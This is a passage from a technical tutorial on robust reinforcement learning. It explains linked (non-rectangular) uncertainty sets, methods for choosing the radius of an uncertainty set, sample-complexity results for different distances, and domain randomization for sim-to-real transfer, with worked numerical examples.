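| Drive | $1 - p$ | $-1$ |
| Slide | $0$ | $2p - 1$ |

The process starts in either state with probability 1/2. Let $x$ be the probability that the policy takes action 1 in Drive, and $y$ the probability that it takes action 1 in Slide. If both states share the same $p$, the expected return is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\, x(1-p) - (1-x) + (1-y)(2p-1) \,\bigr]$$

This is linear in $p$, so the worst case is at one end of the range. At $p = 0$ the return is $x + y/2 - 1$, and at $p = 1$ it is $(x - y)/2$. Both increase with $x$, so the best choice is $x = 1$. The worst-case return is then the smaller of $y/2$ and $(1 - y)/2$. It is highest at $y = 1/2$, where it equals 1/4.

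If each state instead has its own $p$, the adversary chooses $p = 1$ in Drive and $p = 0$ in Slide, which gives a return of $(x + y - 2)/2$. The best policy takes action 1 in both states and guarantees 0. Assuming independence therefore lowers the best guarantee from 1/4 to 0.

It also leads to a different policy. If the states share one $p$, always taking action 1 returns $(1-p)/2$, which falls to 0 at $p = 1$. The policy with $x = 1$ and $y = 1/2$ returns 1/4 for every $p$, because its gains in Slide offset its losses in Drive. Always taking action 1 is still better when $p$ is below 1/2.

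Assuming that the states share one $p$ when they are independent is a more serious mistake than the reverse, because it makes the guarantee false. The policy that was supposed to return at least 1/4 can then return as little as −1/4. If engineers assume independence when the states share one $p$, their guarantee remains valid, because independence allows a larger set of environments, which includes every one that can occur.

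### Why linked sets are hard to solve

In the same example, the best action in Slide depends on the chance of having started in Drive. If the process is certain to start in Slide, the best policy there always takes action 1. If it is equally likely to start in Drive or Slide, the best policy in Slide chooses its action by a coin toss. The decision-maker can see that the current state is Slide but still has to consider what would have happened in Drive under $p$. A Bellman equation can't represent this, because it computes a state's value only from what can follow that state.

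For general linked sets, even finding the worst-case return of a fixed policy is NP-hard. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Goh and colleagues that uses a standard hard problem, the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a tour along one-way roads can visit each of $n$ cities once and return to its starting point.

The proof turns each city into a state. A traveller starts at home and earns a reward of 1 for each time step spent there and nothing elsewhere. The traveller makes no decisions. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road and tries to keep the traveller away from home. Its choices in different states are linked because the probabilities of the roads leading into each city must add up to 1.

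Under this rule, the average time between visits home can't exceed $n$ steps, and the return can't fall below $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. The adversary can reach that minimum only if the traveller comes home after exactly $n$ steps every time, which requires a tour. With four cities and $\gamma = 0.9$, the worst-case return is 2.91 if there is a tour and higher if there is none. A fast way to compute the policy's worst-case return would therefore also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem quickly. Without the linking rule, the adversary could choose the roads out of each city separately, and ordinary value iteration would find the worst case.

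Rectangularity can hardly be weakened without making the Bellman equation invalid. Grand-Clément proves that the equation gives the correct optimal value for every reward function, starting distribution and discount factor only if the set, together with all weighted averages of its members, is rectangular by state. The robust Bellman operator uses only the range of probabilities possible in each state, so it gives the same result for a linked set as for the smallest rectangular set that contains it. If the linked set excludes some combination of these probabilities, some reward functions make that combination the worst, and the equation then gives too low a value.

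The robust Bellman operator is a contraction even when disturbances in different states are linked, so the values still converge. They are valid lower bounds but may be too pessimistic, and an engineer can't tell this from the convergence.

The theorem concerns what holds for every possible reward function, so it does not rule out non-rectangular models for particular rewards. According to Grand-Clément, several non-rectangular models keep favourable properties when the reward does not depend on the next state. When only the reward is uncertain, rectangularity is unnecessary because the expected return is linear in the reward.

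### Partial links

One compromise limits how many states the adversary can disturb. Grand-Clément lists such a model as "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice". Suppose a delivery robot passes through 20 corridors, each of which takes one minute when clear and six when crowded. If the adversary can crowd every corridor, the worst-case journey takes 120 minutes. If it can crowd at most three, the journey takes 35. The engineers have to justify the limit of three, because a day with four crowded corridors would fall outside the guarantee. Ho and colleagues also mention k-rectangular sets, introduced by Mannor and colleagues in 2016, which allow links between the transition probabilities of different states.

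Another compromise is to build the transition probabilities from a few shared factors. In the factor model of Goyal and Grand-Clément (2023), the adversary disturbs the factors, and a change to one factor affects every state that depends on that factor. A model with 1,000 state-action pairs might then have only five independent sources of disturbance.

The factor model assumes that the factors are independent, which may be false. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, give the example of patients whose health depends on genetic background, demographic characteristics and physiology. These factors are typically linked, and the transition probabilities may depend on them nonlinearly. The factor model would then misrepresent the disturbance too, though it might still be more accurate than assuming full independence between states.

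Statistical estimation can also link disturbances in different states. An engineer who estimates all the transition probabilities from one log may use a single confidence region for all of them. As Wang and Si explain, a large error in one state then leaves less room for errors in the others. A rectangular set that contained this region would also include the case where every estimate has its largest possible error at once.

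Some algorithms work on linked sets directly. Wang and Si cite gradient methods by Li and colleagues that can find a policy's true worst-case return, though they require significant computation. They also cite Kumar and colleagues, who identified a family of linked sets that includes a case where this return can be computed in polynomial time.

### Fixed and changing disturbances

The link between disturbances also depends on whether they can change over time. Even if the whole warehouse has the same friction at any moment, the friction may change before the robot reaches the next aisle. The robot then encounters different friction in different states, as if the friction in each state were independent.

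Grand-Clément makes this precise by asking what the adversary knows when it chooses each step's transition probabilities. If it knows the current state and action, a linked set is equivalent to the smallest set containing it that is rectangular by state and action. If it knows the state but not the action, the equivalent set is the smallest containing set that is rectangular by state. If it must choose before it knows the state, the link can still restrict it, although it may be able to infer the state from the previous step.

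A guarantee against a fixed linked disturbance can fail if the disturbance changes over time. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, one action, and a reward of 1 for each step on which the system stays where it is. The disturbance sets a single probability of moving to the first state, which applies from both states. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return is at least 4.99 if the probability never changes. If it can change, an adversary can send the system to the other state at every step, which reduces the return to 0.

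If a set is rectangular by state and the adversary chooses the dynamics without seeing the action, a policy without memory has the same worst-case return whether the dynamics are fixed or change over time. A guarantee calculated for such a set therefore also covers drift that stays within the set.

A policy with memory can gain from a fixed disturbance by learning what it is. Suppose that $p$ in the three-state example is either 0 or 1 and never changes. Without memory, the best policy is again the coin, with a guarantee of 2.37. A policy with memory can toss the coin on the first visit to Start and observe the result. If it reached Good, it repeats the same action forever, and if it reached Bad, it switches to the other action forever. From the second visit on, it always reaches Good, so its return is

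$$\gamma\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\right) \approx 4.29$$

If the adversary can choose $p$ again at every visit, then after the first visit it can predict the policy's action and always send the policy to Bad, so the return falls to 0.45. No other use of memory would guarantee more than the coin policy's 2.37, because the adversary could toss its own coin for $p$ at each visit. Either action would then reach Good half the time, whatever had happened before.

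Even against a fixed disturbance, memory does not always improve the guarantee. If $p$ can take any value from 0 to 1, there is nothing useful to learn at $p = 0.5$, so the best guarantee is 2.37 with or without memory. Memory also does not improve the guarantee for any other convex set that is rectangular by state. It may still be useful, because a policy that starts with a coin toss and then favours whichever action the evidence supports would also return 2.37 at $p = 0.5$, and more at every other fixed value. These gains do not raise the guarantee, which depends only on the worst case.

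A policy may still benefit from taking time into account when the dynamics can change. Grand-Clément describes a linked problem in which the adversary must choose the dynamics before it sees the state. It doesn't know the starting state at the first step, but it can work out the state at later steps. A policy that acts differently on the first step guarantees 5/16, compared with 3/10 for the best policy that ignores time. The gain comes from the adversary's uncertainty about the starting state, since the policy has learned nothing about the dynamics.

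### Learning over a long run

Learning is most valuable when the system runs indefinitely and the aim is a high average reward per step, without discounting, because early mistakes then have a negligible effect on the average. Suppose $p$ in the three-state example is either 0.3 or 0.8 and stays fixed. No policy without memory can guarantee more than 0.25 per step. A policy that learns which value is correct can approach 0.35 if $p$ is 0.3 and 0.4 if $p$ is 0.8, so it guarantees 0.35.

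Wang and Si prove a general version of this for linked sets. The regret of a learning algorithm is the total reward it loses compared with a policy that knew the dynamics from the start. If the expected regret grows more slowly than time for every member of the set, the algorithm has the best possible worst-case average reward. That reward equals the lowest of the best average rewards calculated for each member separately. The proof does not require rectangularity or a robust Bellman equation.

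Such algorithms exist if the system is weakly communicating. Roughly, this means that some policy can get from any state to any other, except for states that the system eventually leaves for good under every policy. Without such a condition, one wrong move could trap the system before the policy had learned to avoid it. Wang and Si construct a case in which every policy's regret grows in proportion to time.

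An algorithm can have a good long-run average and still lose heavily along the way. If regret grows with the square root of time, it might lose 100 in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million, even though its average loss per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

Wang and Si therefore design a policy that starts by acting optimally for the worst-case model, while a statistical test checks whether the observed transitions fit that model. If they don't, the policy switches to a learning algorithm for the rest of the current stage, then starts a new, longer stage. The policy keeps the best worst-case average reward, and its expected total reward never falls more than a constant below what that average would have produced. The result holds only if the dynamics stay fixed for the whole run, so it does not cover friction that drifts as the floor wears.

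## How the size of the uncertainty set is chosen

After deciding which disturbances can occur together, engineers must decide how large each one may be. The uncertainty set usually includes every model within a fixed distance, called the radius, of the nominal model. A radius of zero gives ordinary reinforcement learning on the nominal model. If the radius is very large, the guaranteed performance is too low to be useful. Between these extremes, the choice of radius depends on how the engineers measure distance and which errors they want it to cover.

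### Four distances between transition models

For a given state and action, let $P_0(s')$ be the nominal probability of each next state $s'$, and let $Q(s')$ be its probability under an alternative model.

*Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences. The L1 distance is the whole sum, so it is always twice as large.

$$\mathrm{TV}(Q, P_0) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{s'} |Q(s') - P_0(s')|$$

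Total variation is the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for the same event. A radius of 0.1 lets the adversary move 10 percentage points of probability from the best next states to the worst state in the whole problem.

The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* and the *chi-squared distance* compare each probability with its nominal value:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P_0) = \sum_{s'} Q(s') \log\frac{Q(s')}{P_0(s')}, \qquad \chi^2(Q \,\|\, P_0) = \sum_{s'} \frac{(Q(s') - P_0(s'))^2}{P_0(s')}$$

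Both are infinite if $Q$ gives positive probability to a next state that has zero probability under $P_0$, so a set of any finite radius excludes such a model.

Suppose the nominal chance of a good outcome is 0.8, and the engineers make each radius just large enough to let it fall to 0.7. The same radius then limits rare events very differently:

| Distance | Radius | Highest probability of an event that is nominally 1% | Highest probability of an event that is nominally impossible |
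|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 | 11% | 10% |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.028 | 4.2% | 0 |
| Chi-squared | 0.0625 | 3.5% | 0 |

Kullback-Leibler and chi-squared sets suit disturbances that change how often familiar outcomes occur, but not disturbances that produce new outcomes. For example, a Kullback-Leibler ball around a deterministic simulator contains only that simulator, whatever the radius.

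The *Wasserstein distance* also depends on how far apart the states are. Each way of rearranging $P_0$ into $Q$ has a total, found by multiplying each amount of probability moved by the distance it moves and adding the results. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest such total. Suppose a simulator predicts that a robot will stop exactly at a mark. A Wasserstein radius of 0.5 cm includes a robot that always stops 0.5 cm away, and also one that stops 50 cm away once in a hundred times and on the mark otherwise. Under total variation, a robot that always misses by 0.5 cm and one that always misses by 50 cm are both at a distance of 1 from the simulator.

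Engineers have to choose how to measure the distance between states, and physical distance can be a poor guide to harm. A cup placed 1 cm beyond the edge of a table is close to a safe position, but it falls to the floor.

A radius chosen for one distance cannot be used unchanged for another, but inequalities relate some distances. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (Ramani, 2026) lists several, including Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. A Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.02 therefore keeps total variation within 0.1. A total variation radius does not bound Kullback-Leibler divergence, because two models can be 0.1 apart in total variation and have infinite Kullback-Leibler divergence.

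### Estimation error and future change

The radius of an uncertainty set can cover two gaps. The first is between the estimated model and the environment that produced the data. The second is between that environment and the one where the policy will run. People often use one number for both, but only the first gap shrinks as more data are collected.

Ramani proves a bound that keeps the two apart. The samples come from one distribution of random disturbances, $\mu$, and the policy runs under another, $\mu_{\text{true}}$. With a probability that depends on the radius $\epsilon$ and the number of samples, the policy's loss relative to the best policy for the new environment is at most

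$$K\,\bigl[\,2\psi(\epsilon) + \beta(\mu_{\text{true}}, \mu)\,\bigr]$$

Here $K$ depends on the costs, the dynamics and the discount factor, and $\psi$ converts the radius to a common scale. For the Wasserstein distance, $\psi(\epsilon)$ is $\epsilon$. A larger sample justifies a smaller radius, so the first term can shrink to zero. The second term measures the difference between the two environments and does not depend on the sample size.

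Suppose the dynamics of a pump, estimated from a log, are within an L1 distance of 0.1 of the true dynamics, and wear then shifts the true dynamics by 0.3. The worn pump's dynamics are at least 0.2 from the estimate, so a set of radius 0.1 excludes them. A set of radius $0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4$ is sure to include them, because L1 distances obey the triangle inequality, so the total shift is at most the sum of the two. Wasserstein distances obey it too, but Kullback-Leibler and chi-squared distances do not, so engineers cannot add their radii in this way. They also have to estimate the 0.3 from data other than the old log, such as maintenance records of similar pumps or fresh measurements.

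The meaning of the radius also differs between papers. In Ramani's setting, it covers sampling error, and the aim is a good policy for the true environment. In most theoretical work on robust reinforcement learning, researchers fix the radius in advance and use the data only to locate the centre of the set. Their results do not establish what radius an engineer should choose.

A radius of zero is risky even if the environment will not change. Ramani constructs a small decision problem in which an engineer estimates the model from samples and picks the policy with the lowest predicted cost. For every odd sample size, however large, the policy's true cost exceeds the prediction half the time.

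### A radius from counts

The standard radius for estimation error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to stray from the true probability. Suppose the log contains $n$ transitions for each of $SA$ pairs of state and action, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. The derivation has four steps:

1. For any fixed group of next states, the observed frequency exceeds the true probability by $t$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2nt^2}$.
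2. The L1 distance between the observed and true distributions is twice the largest such excess over all groups. If the L1 distance is at least $\psi$, some group must have an excess of at least $\psi/2$.
3. There are $2^S$ groups, so the probability that any of them has such an excess is at most $2^S e^{-n\psi^2/2}$.
4. There are $SA$ pairs, so the probability that the distance reaches $\psi$ for any pair is at most $SA\,2^S e^{-n\psi^2/2}$.

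Setting the last expression equal to the allowed error probability $\delta$ and solving for $\psi$ gives

$$\psi = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\log\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}}$$

With 10 states, 4 actions and $\delta = 0.05$, the logarithm is 13.6. At $n = 100$ the radius is about 0.52, which lets the adversary move up to 26 percent of the probability at every step. Reaching a radius of 0.1 takes about 2,700 samples for each state-action pair, or about 109,000 in all. With six samples or fewer per pair, the radius exceeds 2, the largest possible L1 distance, so the set contains every possible distribution.

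The factor $2^S$ increases the number of samples needed as the number of states grows. With 100 states, a radius of 0.1 requires about 15,700 samples per state-action pair. Petrik and Russell show that much of this requirement comes from protecting against every possible ordering of the states by value. If the engineers know the order in advance, they need to consider only $S$ groups of next states, and the requirement falls to about 2,700.

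Engineers can also bound each transition probability separately. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) describes sets that are built from exact binomial confidence intervals and allow every possible distribution where there are no data. In the three-state example, if 8 of 10 trials of action 1 reach Good, the 95 percent interval for $p$ is 0.44 to 0.97. This interval contains 0.5, so the coin policy has the best guarantee, 2.37. If 80 of 100 trials reach Good, the interval narrows to 0.71 to 0.87, and always taking action 1 has the best guarantee, 3.35.

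Ruling out transitions that never appear in the log shrinks the set but can exclude transitions that are possible. An outcome with a probability of 1 percent is missing from 100 samples 37 percent of the time. Petrik and Russell rule out unseen transitions for the Hoeffding sets in their experiments. A Kullback-Leibler ball centred on the observed frequencies has the same flaw at every radius, because every distribution in it gives zero probability to outcomes that have not yet occurred.

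### Bayesian credible sets

Hoeffding's inequality holds for every possible distribution, so engineers cannot use it to incorporate what they already know. A Bayesian method starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible dynamics, and updates it with the logged data to obtain a posterior. In an example from Petrik and Russell, the log contains ten transitions from one state, with three to the first next state, two to the second and five to the third. With a prior that favours no distribution over another, the posterior averages of the three transition probabilities are 4/13, 3/13 and 6/13.

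To build a credible set, engineers draw many candidate models from the posterior and measure each one's L1 distance from the average. They then choose the radius that only a fraction $\delta/(SA)$ of the candidates exceed. Petrik and Russell draw 1,000 candidates for each state-action pair. With 40 pairs and $\delta = 0.05$, only about one candidate in 1,000 should lie beyond the radius, so estimating it accurately would require more draws.

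Credible sets help most when the prior is informative. In an inventory control test, the prior assumed normally distributed demand with an unknown mean, and the credible sets gave much tighter bounds than the Hoeffding sets. On RiverSwim, a standard test problem, the prior contained little information and the bounds were only slightly tighter than the Hoeffding ones.

A wrong prior can make a credible set too small. In their single-state tests, Petrik and Russell drew the true model from the same prior that the method used, so those results do not show how much damage a wrong prior would do.

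### Valid bounds from sets that exclude the truth

An uncertainty set can give a valid bound without containing the true model, as the earlier case of $p = 0.9$ showed, and engineers can use this deliberately. Suppose action 1 in the three-state example has reached Good eight times out of ten, and the prior is uniform over $p$. The posterior probability that $p$ is at least 0.53 is then 95 percent. An uncertainty set containing only $p = 0.53$ has zero probability of containing the true value. But always taking action 1 returns 2.51 at $p = 0.53$ and more at any higher value, so 2.51 is a valid lower bound with 95 percent probability.

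The set guards only against errors that would hurt that policy. Its bound of 2.23 for always taking action 2 is probably too high.

With many states, the errors that matter depend on the value function, which in turn depends on the uncertainty set. Petrik and Russell's RSVF algorithm (robustification with sensible value functions) deals with this circularity by alternating between the two:

1. Start a list with one guess for the value function.
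2. For each pair of state and action, draw candidate models from the posterior and calculate the expected next-state value under each. Find the level that this value exceeds with probability $1 - \delta/(SA)$.
3. Build the smallest L1 ball that contains, for every value function on the list, at least one model at or below that level. The centre of the ball can move as well as its radius.
4. Solve the robust MDP with these sets to obtain a new policy and value function.
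5. Check whether the sets are also pessimistic enough for the new value function. If they are, stop. Otherwise add it to the list and return to step 2.

If the algorithm stops, its final value function is a lower bound on the policy's true values with probability at least $1-\delta$. For each state-action pair, the robust calculation gives a next-state value no higher than the true one with probability at least $1-\delta/(SA)$, so this holds for all $SA$ pairs at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. When it does, replacing the robust calculation with the true dynamics never lowers the values. Repeating the true calculation never lowers them either, and they converge to the policy's true values, so the original values cannot be higher than the true ones. The algorithm may never stop, in which case the engineers can use ordinary credible sets for the pairs that still fail the check.

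Petrik and Russell compared the methods by counting violations, cases where the claimed lower bound exceeded the policy's true return. The first test had a single state and action, with five possible next states worth 1 to 5, and the target was a violation rate of at most 5 percent. Over 200 simulated logs, Hoeffding and credible sets had a rate of 0 percent, so their bounds were lower than necessary. RSVF's rate was about 5 percent.

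On RiverSwim, RSVF gave clearly tighter bounds than credible sets, but none of the robust methods had any violations in 100 repetitions. This suggests true violation rates probably below 3 percent, so even RSVF gave up more return than the target required. An earlier workshop paper, *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel and Petrik, 2018), found the same pattern in a model of invasive-species control, where RSVF's bounds were almost twice as tight as those from credible sets, again without violations. The paper attributes the remaining conservatism to adding up error probabilities across states, approximating the sets, and treating the errors in different states as independent.

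### Known scenarios and expert limits

Engineers can list plausible environments instead of choosing a radius. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, build the uncertainty set from a finite list of models $P_1, \dots, P_K$ and the weighted averages of them that the engineers allow. In their inventory example, the models represent low, normal and peak demand. The adversary may choose different weights in different states, so demand can switch from low to peak as stock levels change.

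A scenario set is easy to explain to the people who run a warehouse, and it automatically excludes physically absurd transitions. But it also excludes demand above the listed peak and, less obviously, can miss demand between the scenarios. If daily orders follow a Poisson distribution with an average of 20, they fall between 18 and 22 on about 42 percent of days. Any mixture of Poisson distributions with averages of 10 and 30 puts at most about 7 percent of days in that range. If a policy does worst at moderate demand, the two extreme scenarios will not expose this weakness, so the engineers have to add scenarios in between.

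Without data or scenarios, designers have to set the radius by judgement. Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, call the radius a "robustness budget" and give transitions and rewards separate budgets. Total variation is probably the easiest distance for an expert to judge, because its radius has an everyday meaning that a Kullback-Leibler radius of, say, 0.028 lacks. If a technician says the real machine departs from the simulator's prediction in at most one step out of twenty, whatever the state and action, the total variation radius is 0.05.

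The radius applies to every step, so a limit that seems strict for one step can allow frequent interference over a whole task. With a radius of 0.05, the adversary can interfere at least once in 64 percent of 20-step runs.

### Learned radii

A fixed radius may be too large in calm conditions and too small in turbulent ones. In *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Guo (2026) trains a neural network to predict a Wasserstein radius from current conditions. Part of the training penalizes each unit of shortfall in the radius nine times as heavily as each unit of excess, which pushes the radius towards a level that 90 percent of forecast errors stay below.

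Guo tested the method on daily investment in 20 large US companies. Over 515 test days, the learned radius averaged 24.3 and the annualized return was 26.3 percent. A fixed radius of 35.4, chosen on earlier data, gave 27.5 percent. The learned radius did slightly better, however, in periods when prices had fallen from their peak.

The learned radius contained 76 percent of forecast errors, short of the 90 percent target. Guo attributes the shortfall to other parts of the training, which rewarded good decisions and small radii. Without the calibration penalty, the radius shrank so much that no errors fell within it, and the annualized return fell to −10.6 percent. When strict coverage matters, Guo suggests conformal calibration, which corrects the radius using held-out data. This correction still depends on future errors resembling the held-out ones.

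The test is also limited as evidence about reinforcement learning. Coverage here means that one day's outcome fell close to the forecast, which is weaker than having the true distribution inside the uncertainty set. The investment choices also do not affect future prices, whereas a robot's actions determine which states it faces next.

### Sweeping the radius

Engineers who cannot defend any single radius can solve the problem for many of them and compare the results. In the three-state example with a nominal $p$ of 0.8, let the radius be the most by which the true $p$ can differ from 0.8:

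| Radius | Best policy | Return at $p = 0.8$ | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always action 1 | 3.79 | 3.79 |
| 0.1 | Always action 1 | 3.79 | 3.32 |
| 0.2 | Always action 1 | 3.79 | 2.84 |
| 0.4 | Coin | 2.37 | 2.37 |

Up to a radius of 0.3, the policy stays the same and only the guarantee falls. Just above 0.3, where $p$ could be below 0.5, the best policy changes to the coin. To choose between these policies, the engineers therefore only need to know whether $p$ could be below 0.5, which is much easier to ask an expert about or to test than the exact radius.

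Larger problems usually have more than one such threshold, but the sweep still shows which range of radii leads to the same decision and how much nominal return is lost with each further step. It doesn't show how far the real system will depart from the model. An engineer who picks a radius because its guarantee looks attractive is assuming, without evidence, that the real system will stay within that radius. Engineers who choose the radius by testing policies in altered simulators need new simulators for the final evaluation, or the result will look better than it should.

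### How the distance affects the data needed

The choice of distance also changes how much data a learner needs. Theorists usually study this with a simulator that supplies samples of any state and action on request. The radius $\sigma$ is fixed, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the learner must find a policy whose worst-case return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. For ordinary reinforcement learning, with no uncertainty set, the total number of samples grows in proportion to

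$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3 \varepsilon^2}$$

if one ignores constants and logarithms. One might expect robustness to raise this figure every time. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness*, a 2023 paper by Shi and colleagues, showed that it can raise or lower it, depending on the distance. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, set out these results in their current form.

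Under total variation, the requirement is

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2 \max\{1-\gamma,\, \sigma\}\, \varepsilon^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, this is a twentieth of the data that ordinary learning needs. With a chi-squared uncertainty set, robust learning needs at least as much data as ordinary learning, and about 100 times as much when $\gamma = 0.99$ and the radius is 1.

Part of the explanation is that the distances treat small errors in the estimated model differently. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1 percent, and a learner with 100 samples estimates it as 0, 1 or 2 percent. With a total variation radius of 0.1, the highest probability that the set allows is 10, 11 or 12 percent, so an error of one percentage point in the estimate shifts the worst case by one point. With a chi-squared radius of 0.0625, the highest probability is 0, 3.5 or 5.5 percent, so the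 same error shifts the worst case by two to three and a half points.

The rest of the explanation makes the saving under total variation less impressive. At every step, the adversary can send the system to the worst state with probability $\sigma$, so a good position is soon lost and the distant future matters less. Chen and colleagues note that robust values therefore span a narrower range. In ordinary learning with $\gamma = 0.99$, the values of two states can differ by up to 100. With $\sigma = 0.2$, they can differ by at most

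$$\frac{1}{1 - \gamma(1-\sigma)} = \frac{1}{0.208} \approx 4.8$$

An error of 1 is small on the first scale and large on the second. If both learners had to be accurate to 1 percent of their own range, the robust one would need about 20 times as much data as the ordinary one. The robust learner needs less data only when both are held to the same absolute error.

For Kullback-Leibler sets, the amount of data needed was unclear until November 2026, when Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) proved upper and lower bounds that together cover every radius in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*. The amount depends on $p_{\min}$, the smallest nonzero nominal probability.

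If the radius is below both $(1-\gamma)^2$ and $p_{\min}$, robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning, up to constants and logarithms. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $p_{\min} = 0.01$, that means a radius below 0.0001. At a radius of 1, the lower limit on the data needed is about 270 times what ordinary learning needs. For these values, the upper and lower limits never differ by more than a factor of about 10, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The gap can be wider when $p_{\min}$ is smaller than $1-\gamma$.

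Once the radius reaches $\log(1/p_{\min})$, which is 4.6 in this example, the adversary can make any nominally possible next state certain, because moving all the probability to a state with nominal probability $P_0(s')$ gives a divergence of exactly $\log(1/P_0(s'))$. The learner then only has to find out which next states are possible, without estimating their probabilities, and the number of samples it needs grows in proportion to $SA/p_{\min}$, however accurate the answer must be. For an outcome with a probability of 1 percent, about 300 samples give a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. A larger radius adds no further protection, because the set still excludes every next state that has zero probability under the nominal model.

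## Disturbances modelled as physical parameters, forces and altered actions

Engineers who train a policy in a simulator vary quantities that the simulator already contains, such as a robot's mass, floor friction, motor strength, or the delay before a command takes effect. They may also push the simulated robot or corrupt its commands. They rarely choose a radius for transition probabilities.

Let $\xi$ be the simulator's adjustable parameters and $P_\xi$ the dynamics they produce. A range $\Xi$ of parameter values defines the uncertainty set $\{P_\xi : \xi \in \Xi\}$. This set is usually not rectangular, because a parameter such as a robot's mass has the same value in every state. The set excludes physically absurd transitions, but also every real effect that the simulator leaves out.

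### Where the ranges come from

Engineers usually calibrate the simulator against the physical system, then vary its parameters around the calibrated values, according to Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*. For a robotic hand trained entirely in simulation, OpenAI drew surface friction and joint damping from continuous intervals and varied the appearance of the object in the hand.

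A manufacturer's tolerance can give a range for a new part, but a worn part may fall outside it. Engineers can also try a policy on the hardware, widen the range of whichever parameter seems to have caused a failure, and train again. Or they can start with narrow ranges and widen them automatically whenever the policy performs well. The final ranges reflect what the policy can handle in simulation, which may differ from the conditions the robot will meet.

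System identification means estimating a simulator's parameters from measurements of the real system. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared it with wider training ranges on a motor-driven pendulum. A second simulator with hidden parameters stood in for the real pendulum. Its mass was 2.0 and its length 1.5, while the initial guess was 1.0 for both. Returns in this task are negative, so values closer to zero are better:

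| Measurement runs | Values used in training | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Initial guess only | −771 |
| 0 | 0.3 to 3.0 for both parameters | −749 |
| 5 | Estimate only | about −420 |
| 10 | Estimate only | −344 |
| 50 | Estimate only | −337 |
| 50 | Estimate plus or minus 50% | about −516 |

Training on the range from 0.3 to 3.0, which contained the true values, did no better, within statistical error, than training on the wrong guess. Rizvi and Tomar's explanation is that a policy trained for the whole range is mediocre on any particular pendulum. Measuring the parameters helped, even though the estimate after 50 runs was still 0.64 away from the true values, compared with 1.12 for the initial guess.

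These conditions favoured measurement because only two parameters were unknown and the simulator could reproduce the hidden pendulum exactly. If a simulator leaves out gear play or contact effects, no choice of mass and length can remove the error, and Rizvi and Tomar expect wider ranges to be more useful in such cases. The policies trained on wide ranges may also have needed more than the 75,000 training steps each policy received.

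Engineers with a log from the real system can fit a whole distribution of parameters to it. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, study the distribution $p$ that makes the logged transitions most likely:

$$\max_{p} \sum_{(s,a,s')} \log \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\bigl[P_\xi(s' \mid s,a)\bigr]$$

They prove that, as the log grows, this distribution shrinks to the true parameter value. The proof assumes that the simulator can reproduce the real system exactly and that the data are sufficient to distinguish the true parameters from all others. A distribution that has shrunk to a point gives no protection against later wear. Its width is a poor measure of the engineers' uncertainty. For example, with a single logged transition, the most likely distribution puts all its weight on whichever parameter value explains that transition best.

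A confidence region works better with small samples. In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) analyse linear systems with a quadratic cost. They draw training parameters uniformly from a confidence region around the estimate. The region's width halves each time the number of experiments $N$ quadruples. The resulting controller's excess cost over the optimum falls in proportion to $1/N$, the best possible rate up to a constant factor.

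Fujinami and colleagues also study a robust controller that minimizes the largest excess cost over the same region. Their bound for this controller is larger by a factor of up to the number of unknown parameters. But the bound can apply after fewer experiments, because the controller can stabilize a system that the engineers know only roughly.

### Domain randomization

Domain randomization uses the ranges as follows:

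1. Choose a distribution $\mu$ over the parameters, often uniform over each range.
2. At the start of each simulated run, draw $\xi$ from $\mu$ and keep it fixed until the run ends.
3. Let the policy act in that simulator and record the results.
4. Update the policy to raise its average return over many such runs, then repeat.

The objective is $\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}[J(\pi; P_\xi)]$. Most applications are in robotics. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the method to vehicle powertrains and notes that engineers have rarely used it to control mechanical vibration.

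If $\xi$ changed independently at every step instead of staying fixed during a run, many of the errors would cancel out. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) points out that a controller designed for such step-by-step variation is robust mainly in an average sense.

Because the objective is an average, a combination of parameter values can lie within the training ranges and still hardly affect training. With ten independent parameters, the chance that all of them fall in the worst tenth of their ranges is one in ten billion. A policy could fail on those combinations with no noticeable effect on its average return.

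In the three-state example, suppose $p$ is either 0 or 1 with equal probability and stays fixed during a run. Always taking action 1 returns 4.74 if $p$ is 1 and 0 if $p$ is 0, so it averages 2.37. The coin policy returns 2.37 in both cases. Domain randomization ranks the two policies equally because their averages are equal, even though the coin policy has a far better worst case. If policies have memory, they can infer $p$ from the first result, as shown earlier, so the one with the highest average return also has a good worst case.

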